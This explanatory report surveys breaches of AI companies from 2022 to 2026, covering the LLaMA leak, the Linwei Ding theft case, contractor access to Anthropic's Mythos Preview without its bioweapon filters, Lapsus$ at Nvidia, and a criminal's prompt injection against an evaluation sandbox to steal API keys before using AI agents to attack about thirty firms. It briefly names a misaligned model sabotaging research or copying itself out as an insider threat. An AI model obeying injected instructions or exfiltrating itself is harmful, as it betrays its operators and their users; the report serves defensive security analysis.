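# Who has breached AI companies so far, and what the record implies for security priorities

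## What counts as a breach of an AI company, and what is there to take?

The public record of how companies that build or serve artificial intelligence lose valuable material runs from a theft at the chip maker Nvidia in 2022 to the autumn of 2026. Hackers have broken in, employees have carried files out, security failures at suppliers have affected the companies that rely on them, and AI companies themselves have left material publicly accessible online. A company that concludes from this record that it should expect careless settings and stolen passwords will spend its security budget differently from one that expects a foreign intelligence service.

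Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable models. "AI company" is a broader term that also includes chip makers, model-sharing hubs, hosting services and training data suppliers. A break-in at a model hub is a breach of an AI company, but it is not evidence that a frontier developer lost anything.

### What a thief could take

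The most expensive single item is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a capable thief might infer from the weights themselves. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, cut off access to it or recall it.

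The size of a model's weights helps defenders. A frontier model fills terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and may show up on the network. Size does not protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and results that make models cheaper or better to train. RAND observes that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. A rival with these secrets still has to pay for computing power and data, but it can skip the failed experiments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, lists research and software that would let an adversary build comparable models as a separate asset to protect.

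Source code overlaps with these secrets but covers more, since most of a company's code runs products and internal tools. A competitor can learn about features and plans from it, and an attacker will search it for flaws and for passwords that a programmer forgot to remove.

Training data is harder to keep exclusive because, as RAND notes, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The part worth stealing is the data a developer has paid specialists to write or label, which shows a rival what the developer is trying to teach its models. An intruder who can also alter the data could do more harm by planting examples that give the finished model a hidden behaviour.

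Customer data means names, billing details and people's conversations with a chatbot, which may contain medical worries or a draft contract. Criminals can sell it, use it for fraud, or threaten to publish it unless the company pays. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of breaches in all industries, found ransomware, a form of extortion, in 48% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, although 69% of ransomware victims did not pay.

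Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. Thieves want them mainly to reach everything else on this list, but a stolen access key also lets a thief run a company's models at a customer's expense.

A thief may also want only to use an unreleased model. This doesn't require copying any files, since a working login is enough until the company notices and closes it. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* explains that internal models are especially attractive to thieves because developers keep some versions without the usual safeguards, for testing, and deliberately train others to misbehave, for research. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

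A model's answers are valuable in themselves because a rival can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and it requires no access to the weights. A rival that distils through ordinary paid accounts may break the terms of service, but it has not entered a closed system, so its conduct falls outside the three kinds of breach that follow.

### Intrusion, leak and exposure

An intrusion is access to a system by someone who never had permission to enter it. For example, a hacker might buy an engineer's password on a criminal forum and log in to the company's code repository.

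A leak occurs when someone releases or takes material they had permission to use. For example, a researcher might copy training recipes to a private drive the week before joining a competitor.

An exposure is material that a company leaves open to outsiders by mistake, such as a folder of customer chats set to "public", whether or not anyone takes it.

The first example is an intrusion even though the hacker's password is genuine and the login looks normal. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) classifies logging in with stolen but valid credentials as unlawful access, alongside exploiting software flaws. That classification also covers failed attempts, but a list of breaches has to leave them out because large companies reject bad logins all day.

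An employee can commit either an intrusion or a leak. VERIS, the vocabulary Verizon uses to classify its cases, separates the two. In the summary by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, "hacking" covers deliberate access without authorisation or beyond it, and "misuse" is the unapproved use of access that a person already has. An engineer who forces his way into a folder closed to him has therefore committed an intrusion, while copying a folder that he opens every day for his job is a leak.

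Exposures are the hardest kind to count. Verizon calls an event a "breach" only when disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed, so the open folder of chats is only an "incident" until someone shows that a stranger read it. Here we use "breach" in its looser, ordinary sense, which covers all three kinds. We therefore need to ask whether anyone took the material in each exposure, and a company with poor logs may be unable to tell.

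### Who did it, and how they got in

People who argue about AI security often mix actors with routes when they compare insiders, criminals and misconfiguration with states. Insiders, criminals and states are actors, meaning those responsible for a breach. Misconfiguration (a wrong setting that leaves a system open) and supply-chain compromise (reaching a company through software or a supplier that it trusts) are routes. Verizon records the actor and the action in separate fields in its data.

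Suppose a foreign intelligence service finds the open folder of chats and copies it. The route is misconfiguration and the actor is a state. If an analyst files the case under "misconfiguration", it is missing from the count of breaches by states. The same thing happens whenever investigators learn how a thief got in but not who it was. Server logs may show the route plainly, while the intruder's identity has to be inferred, so a count that mixes routes and actors will tend to undercount actors, especially those who took care to hide.

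Mistakes by staff, by contrast, inflate the insider count. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, a page from the 2024 edition of its yearly study, attributes 73% of breaches by "internal" actors to miscellaneous errors, so a headline about disloyal employees based on the total would mislead. The label also depends on what follows the mistake, because under the rule in VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an employee whose wrong setting lets an outsider in does not count as the actor.

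Even the actor labels overlap. "Insider" describes a person's position, "state" describes whom the person works for, and "criminal" usually describes a motive, so an engineer paid by a foreign government is both an insider and a state actor. Classification schemes also draw the boundaries in different places. VERIS has a third class, "partner", for people at outside firms, but in AI security "insider" usually includes contractors and anyone else with authorised access, and this report uses it that way. The Open Risk Manual's *Threat Actor* counts former employees as outsiders. Thiergart and colleagues add a distinct form of insider threat that the designers of older schemes did not foresee, a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

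One breach can fit four categories. Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an employee of a data supplier, who uses his own valid login to copy files from a folder that the AI company should have closed to suppliers. The breach involves an insider, a state, a supplier and a misconfiguration, so a tally that allows one label per incident would leave out three of them.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

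*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report cited above for training costs, avoids this confusion by arranging attackers and attack routes in a grid. The columns are five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, which rank attackers by people, time and money. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that could hold off attackers in that category.

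| Attacker category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and far better access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
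| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The categories' definitions matter more than their titles, so a criminal gang with a state's resources would belong in OC4. The categories are cumulative, so an OC5 attacker can do everything an OC1 attacker can. OC3 is unusual because it combines insiders and crime syndicates. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because a sound defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

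The security levels are cumulative too. SL1 includes multi-factor login and a log of who opened what. SL2 keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, but its threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and software that lets staff work with the weights but not copy them freely. SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 for a completely isolated network with eight independent layers of security. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where one could only "plausibly" claim that a system would thwart most of the operations it faces. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024.

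The rows of the grid are 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, defeating access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or private communications, physical entry, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The routes therefore include misconfigurations and compromised suppliers, which several kinds of attacker could exploit. For each pairing of route and attacker, Nevo and colleagues scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences.

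Exploiting exposed credentials scores 3 for an amateur, 4 for a crime syndicate or insider and 5 for a state. Exploiting wrong settings scores 2 for an amateur and 3 for a top-priority state operation. Access to a large stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered, scores 1 for an amateur, 2 for a syndicate and 5 for the strongest states. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for attackers below OC4. An attack by one of those eight would suggest a state, but a stolen password would not help identify the attacker, since every kind of attacker can use one.

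The scores are judgements about what an attacker could do, not measurements of how often anyone has done it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and settled on what it called a "center of mass" of their opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers. Its scale covers only the protection of weights, not of source code, architecture or training data, so a developer could earn a high level and still lose its customers' records through a careless supplier.

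RAND's scale was still the common standard in mid-2026. Thiergart and colleagues took the name SL5 and the description of the attacker from it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* uses it to place frontier developers at roughly SL3, which is its author's estimate, not an audit result.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for the incidents in the record falls into four grades. The strongest evidence that a breach happened is confirmation by the victim, in a customer notice, a blog post or a regulatory filing, because companies rarely invent a breach of their own. Confirmation is weaker evidence of how much was taken, because companies have a motive to describe the loss narrowly and know only what their logs recorded.

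A finding by a court or government is often better evidence of who was responsible. A guilty verdict comes after both sides have tested the evidence, but an indictment is only an accusation, and a government that blames another state may publish little of its evidence.

The reliability of reports from unnamed sources depends on the outlet, and they are more credible when a second outlet confirms them independently. A claim that comes only from the attacker is the weakest evidence, because the attacker may be trying to sell the data or frighten the victim into paying. Sample files can show that the attacker has genuine data, but they are little help in judging how much was taken, and old data can be presented as new. An exposure found by an outside security researcher rests on the researcher's word until the company acknowledges it, at which point it counts as confirmed.

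This report grades each claim within an incident separately. If a company confirms that a hacker got in, but only unnamed officials connect the hacker to a government, the intrusion is confirmed and the attribution (the judgement of who was behind it) is reported. Such gaps are normal. Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, and still complains of a "culture of secrecy" that hides the details of individual cases. Where nobody has identified the intruder, the report lists the actor as unknown. Counting these cases as crime because most hacking is criminal would build that assumption into the results.

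## Which insiders and approved users have leaked or taken models and secrets?

The first big leak of a major company's model weights came after Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations on 24 February 2023. Applicants had to agree to a noncommercial licence. Those Meta approved could download the models and run them on their own machines, whereas OpenAI and Google kept their newest models on their own servers and only let outsiders send requests to them.

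About a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Other users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, but by then people were adapting the models to ordinary hardware. One programmer ran a mid-sized version on a laptop, and another ran the largest on a single Nvidia chip. The licence still restrained only people willing to obey it, such as a Stanford team that had built its own variant and held back the weights while it talked to Meta.

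Neither Meta nor the senators who later questioned it named the person who passed the files on. Meta acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", in a statement to the news site Vice that Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reproduces. That could mean that an applicant lied to get approval, or that people got the files from someone who already had them. In both cases the files left through a download that Meta had set up for outsiders, and Meta did not report a break-in. The leak therefore appears to have come from an approved recipient, though this is an inference from how the files were distributed.

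On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the models would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's servers, or in a limited environment run by Meta.

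That last suggestion would probably have prevented the leak, since researchers who can only query a model have no file to pass on. But it would also have limited their research, because, as the senators acknowledged, a full copy allows kinds of testing that closed systems do not. Meta had accepted the risk of copying in exchange for outside research, so the case is poor evidence of how well it guarded models it did not intend to share.

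### Linwei Ding at Google

Google engineer Linwei Ding copied documents that the company did not intend to share. He joined in May 2019 and worked on the software that lets graphics chips run AI programs efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about the chips, the machines and the software that ran them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which widened the original charges against him, sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units; the systems Google builds around those chips and around graphics chips it buys; the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer; and a custom network card. The secrets concern how to build and run the machines on which Google trains its models, and include no model weights.

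Prosecutors date Ding's first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series to 2 May 2023. Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its arrest announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, that this method evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors for sensitive material leaving the network. The software was presumably less likely to flag a new PDF than a copy of the original document.

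Accounts of the size of the theft differ because they count different things. The first indictment, in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, and the second more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, cites more than two thousand pages. The 14,000 pages seem to be everything the engineer uploaded, and the two thousand only those that contained trade secrets.

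Google's security was reasonable by ordinary standards. Prosecutors had reason to stress this, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Staff scanned badges at the doors, and cameras covered most entrances. Employees logged in with two-factor authentication from devices that the network recognised. Google logged file transfers, restricted network access for staff travelling in China, and limited the documents that Ding took to people who needed them for their work, including Ding.

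While Ding was copying, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him a job in June 2022 as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own firm, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. A document he circulated there referred to Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

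Google caught Ding after a much later upload, on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files from its network to a second personal account while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plan to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

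Google did not suspend Ding's access, lock his laptop or search his network history until around 29 December, when it learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The search found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, so Google's records had held evidence of the first copying for about nineteen months. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December, making it seem that he was at his US office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

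In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000. He was fined a further $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

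The sentence is short compared with the legal maximum of ten years for each theft count, but longer than the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. His descriptions of the crime are hard to reconcile. In August he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

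It is unclear how much anyone benefited from the files. Ding's lawyer said at trial that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors pointed out that he had told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. His lawyers say Zhisuan is now defunct.

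### One theft, two charges

Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage are separate crimes in American law, but one act of copying can be both. Ding faced one charge of each for every category of documents. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that he could not face that charge because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria disagreed because the text of the law does not require a government to have been involved. An employee acting alone for his own profit can therefore commit economic espionage if he knows that a foreign state will gain.

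Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped to please the Chinese government. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited national AI policies. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power, and an internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as potential customers. But all of this came at least six months after the main copying ended, and Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer from it what Ding had intended when he took the files.

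The government argued that Ding might have formed the plan as early as May 2022. It also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime, and that his interest in working with the state was plain by then. Chhabria answered the second argument by saying that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's own lawyer said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". The acquittal therefore depends partly on how the government argued its case, and it does not rule out that Ding was thinking of helping the Chinese state by the end of 2023. The government could appeal, but it had not announced a decision when The Next Web reported the ruling in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

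In a record of who has breached AI companies, Ding counts as an insider. A court has established that he stole secrets, but not that he was linked to a state. Even if his espionage convictions had survived, they would have established whom he meant to benefit, but not that any official had recruited or directed him. In January an FBI official nonetheless said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". A tally based on that announcement would record a state operation that the government never had to prove, and would rely on convictions that no longer stand.

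### Researchers dismissed at OpenAI

Ding's case is unusually well documented because it went to trial. When an employer instead fires someone it suspects of leaking, outsiders may learn little more than the person's name. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for keeping very powerful future AI systems under control. Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time in safety research.

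The Decoder noted that it was not known at the time what information the two had allegedly shared, and OpenAI had not explicitly commented. The Decoder suggested a possible link to Q*, an OpenAI project that had become public through a leak, but had no evidence connecting the men to it. The dismissals are reported, but the leak behind them remains an allegation. Counting them with Ding's theft as a second case of an employee taking secrets would be a mistake, because the public does not know whether the information was a valuable method, an embarrassing fact or something trivial.

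### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, people working for Anthropic's suppliers used its Mythos Preview model without permission. Anthropic was offering the model only to a limited number of companies for testing, saying it could enable dangerous cyberattacks.

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Its source was a person familiar with the matter who asked not to be named. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the claim much stronger than an anonymous boast. According to The Next Web, the group's members shared an interest in finding out about unreleased AI models. They reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking.

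One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used this person's credentials, combined with details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI systems, to locate the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor.

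Anthropic reported on 14 August that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. It did so in a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers that its models pose, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the relevant passage. The contractors worked for data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and rate training examples, and they exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic confirmed the incident after an outside tip in April, and says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. According to the report, nobody took model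 weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

The two accounts differ in some details. The press described a contractor's login and a group of outsiders, while Anthropic described several contractors, a flaw and a key. According to The Next Web, the Risk Report mentions neither the forum nor Mercor.

The two accounts still most likely describe one incident. Both involve contractors, the same restricted model and the same month, and in both the company first heard from outside. Fortune (2026) places the announcement of Mythos earlier in April, so the access Bloomberg described had lasted at most three weeks when Bloomberg published, which is consistent with the two weeks Anthropic reported. The accounts differ as one would expect when a participant describes getting in and a company describes the weakness that made it possible. Two separate incidents would also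 mean that Anthropic described one in August and left out the one it had publicly promised to investigate. No source states outright that the incidents are the same, but a tally should count them once.

The incident counts as an intrusion under this record's definitions, even though it began with people who had authorised access. The contractors were allowed to do certain work with certain models, but they bypassed a restriction to reach others. Any forum members who had no job at a supplier were also intruders, since they had no authorised access. The claim that no weights left the company comes only from Anthropic, but it is plausible because an API key does not by itself give access to a model's files.

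The Risk Report also discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had that access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

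Anthropic used one of its own models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about those eleven months, though a search by a model could have missed some misuse. Anthropic itself concluded that similar problems elsewhere, unknown to it, had become more likely.

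### What the insiders already had

The known insiders were probably the indiscreet ones, and the way their cases came to light suggests that others have gone undetected. Somebody posted LLaMA on a public message board, and the Mythos group showed its access to a journalist. Ding pitched his company to a room of investors while still employed by Google. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, told The Wire China that he had seen similar behaviour in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly". A more discreet employee who copied the same documents, never used a second account and left for a new job a year later might well have escaped notice.

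Ding used his own access at Google, the LLaMA files went to people Meta had approved, and at least one member of the Mythos group held a contractor's genuine credentials. Defenses that keep out people without access, such as stronger passwords, would have changed nothing in the first two cases and perhaps little in the third. Narrow permissions, limits on copying and log review can constrain people who have access because these measures take effect after login. Google had logs of Ding's activity but did not find the evidence in them until he drew attention to himself.

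RAND's third security level limits copying of model weights, but the same limits would protect design documents less well, because engineers have to read those documents to do their work. Ding needed only to copy text from one window into another.

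## What have criminals and lone hackers taken directly from AI companies?

An outsider must first get the kind of access that Linwei Ding and Anthropic's contractors already had. Lapsus$, the hacking group that broke into the chip maker Nvidia in February 2022, usually got it by buying an employee's password or tricking someone into handing one over.

Nvidia discovered the break-in on 23 February. The hackers had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun leaking it, the company said in a statement quoted in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. Nvidia had no evidence of ransomware or of a link to the war in Ukraine. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility on 26 February and said it had copied more than a terabyte of data, according to IT Pro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*.

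The only source for the claim that Lapsus$ took a terabyte of data from Nvidia is Lapsus$ itself. Estimates of how much the group published vary. A user of the hardware forum TechPowerUp who downloaded the archive gave its compressed size as 18 gigabytes, while Video Games Chronicle's *A hacker group has reportedly stolen Nvidia's DLSS source code* described a 75-gigabyte download of more than 400,000 files. These figures probably describe the first instalment, compressed and uncompressed. The highest figure, about 150 gigabytes, comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a US panel of officials and private experts, does not name the victim, but its footnotes cite coverage of Nvidia. Its figure is about a seventh of what Lapsus$ claimed to have.

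Hackers took email addresses and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, from Nvidia. *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of leaked passwords, lists 71,300 accounts. Attackers can crack hashes by scrambling millions of guesses in the same way and looking for matches. Hackers cracked many of Nvidia's hashes and passed the results around.

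Lapsus$ also appears to have taken two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to mark their programs as genuine. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, the programs that operate hardware, according to a researcher quoted by Arghire in *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack*. Criminals later used the certificates to sign files containing malware, so the theft also harmed Windows users.

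The hackers' demands were odd for an extortion gang. They threatened to release confidential files unless Nvidia removed a limit that made its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. They then told Nvidia to make its graphics drivers open source "from now on and forever". When the threats failed, the group offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, but Arghire describes the $1 million as the apparent price of the stolen data. It is not known whether anyone paid.

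None of these demands concerned AI, and Lapsus$ said it was acting for gamers and cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia is in this record more because of its products than because of what the thieves wanted. The leaked files reportedly included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images with a neural network, although the evidence was a screenshot from an anonymous source. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*, the files also mentioned future chip designs, including Blackwell.

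### Who Lapsus$ were

The Cyber Safety Review Board counted eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil. Several were juveniles. The board received no evidence of links to any state.

In August 2023 a London jury found that two of them, Arion Kurtaj and Thalha Jubair, had committed offences against Nvidia and the telephone company BT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). Kurtaj was 16 or 17 at the time of the offences and Jubair about a year younger, according to the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). Police had arrested Kurtaj on 24 January 2022 and seized his phones and laptops, but the Nvidia attack came a month later.

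A judge had ruled Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts, although press reports called both findings convictions. The judge then made a hospital order. In September 2025 the Court of Appeal held that jurors should not have heard about his earlier hacking convictions, but it upheld the findings because the rest of the case was very strong. At the trial, Nvidia's director of software product security had given evidence and produced the company's internal report linking the attack to Lapsus$. The attribution is therefore much firmer than for most break-ins, where investigators know an intruder's methods but have no defendant.

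Nvidia gave no details of how the hackers got in, so their usual methods are the best available guide. The Cyber Safety Review Board studied Lapsus$ together with similar groups, because researchers could not always tell them apart. Members of these groups bought working logins from specialist brokers. They also phoned help desks, posing as employees, and asked for password resets. Some sent an employee repeated login prompts, sometimes late at night, until the person approved one.

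Hackers also used SIM swaps to intercept login codes sent by text message. They took over the accounts of telephone company staff and used them to move a victim's number to a phone they controlled. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders and offered up to $20,000 a week for help with SIM swaps at telephone companies. Once inside a network, such attackers searched for passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets, chat channels and scripts. Researchers saw no use of zero-days.

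Such a group belongs around OC2 or OC3 under RAND's definitions, since it had few people, bought much of what it needed and relied on known flaws. The board found that the most resilient organisations used login codes from an app or a physical token and noticed suspicious account activity quickly. Both measures defend against anyone using a stolen password.

### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, in an article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its sources, two people familiar with the incident who asked not to be named, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

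*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", but the spokesperson did not describe the issue or the posts. This confirms the break-in, but not the reported account of what the hacker read and did not reach.

The intruder did not reach the weights, but the loss may still have been serious, because researchers' discussions of unreleased work may contain algorithmic secrets. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these posts contained such secrets or were mostly gossip about projects, in which case the loss was small.

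OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. The published accounts include no evidence for that belief. A lack of known ties is a weak reason by itself, because a competent intelligence service would try to hide them. The executives may have known more, such as a name or a message from the hacker, but investigators with access to government intelligence had no chance to test their conclusion. The intruder has never been publicly identified, so this report lists the actor as unknown and notes the company's belief.

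After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His argument does not depend on the intruder having been a spy, because if a private individual could read the forum, a state presumably could have too. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaking. He called his dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to it.

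### A criminal in search of an unreleased model

The OpenAI hacker's aims are unknown, but those of a criminal who attacked AI companies in 2026 are better documented because the attacker was using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude to plan and carry out attacks, so Anthropic could presumably read their instructions. It would have seen much less of any work they did with other companies' models.

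Anthropic calls this actor GTG-50020, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". The actor speaks Russian, is motivated by money and previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those attacks, the actor copied about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

The actor then targeted an AI vendor that ran an automated evaluation sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The sandbox held credentials, including the production API keys that the vendor used to send requests to several companies' models. The actor planted malicious instructions in the material that the sandbox processed and obtained the credentials without needing to steal an employee's password. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text supplied by an attacker as a command.

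The actor used the keys to run the AI models at the vendor's expense while continuing to attack the vendor and other targets. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The actor reused the one attack path that had worked, with small changes for each target. The operator chose the targets, and AI agents running in parallel did much of the work, some looking for weaknesses and others trying to exploit them.

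The actor's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the actor tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed, and never got into Anthropic's own systems. This is the company's account of its own security, but it is more believable because the actor kept trying different routes, which suggests that none had worked.

GTG-50020's confirmed success is the theft from the evaluation vendor. Anthropic does not say how many of the other thirty companies lost anything, so crediting the group with thirty breaches would count targets as victims. It is also hard to tell how many of the targets were frontier developers, because many "AI companies" are small firms that build products on someone else's model.

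In the Mythos incident in the spring of 2026, people with a contractor's genuine credentials reached an unreleased Anthropic model, while a professional criminal with a swarm of AI agents apparently never did. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a developer's list of approved testers deserves at least as much attention as its outer defences. Anthropic reports that other groups are already trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

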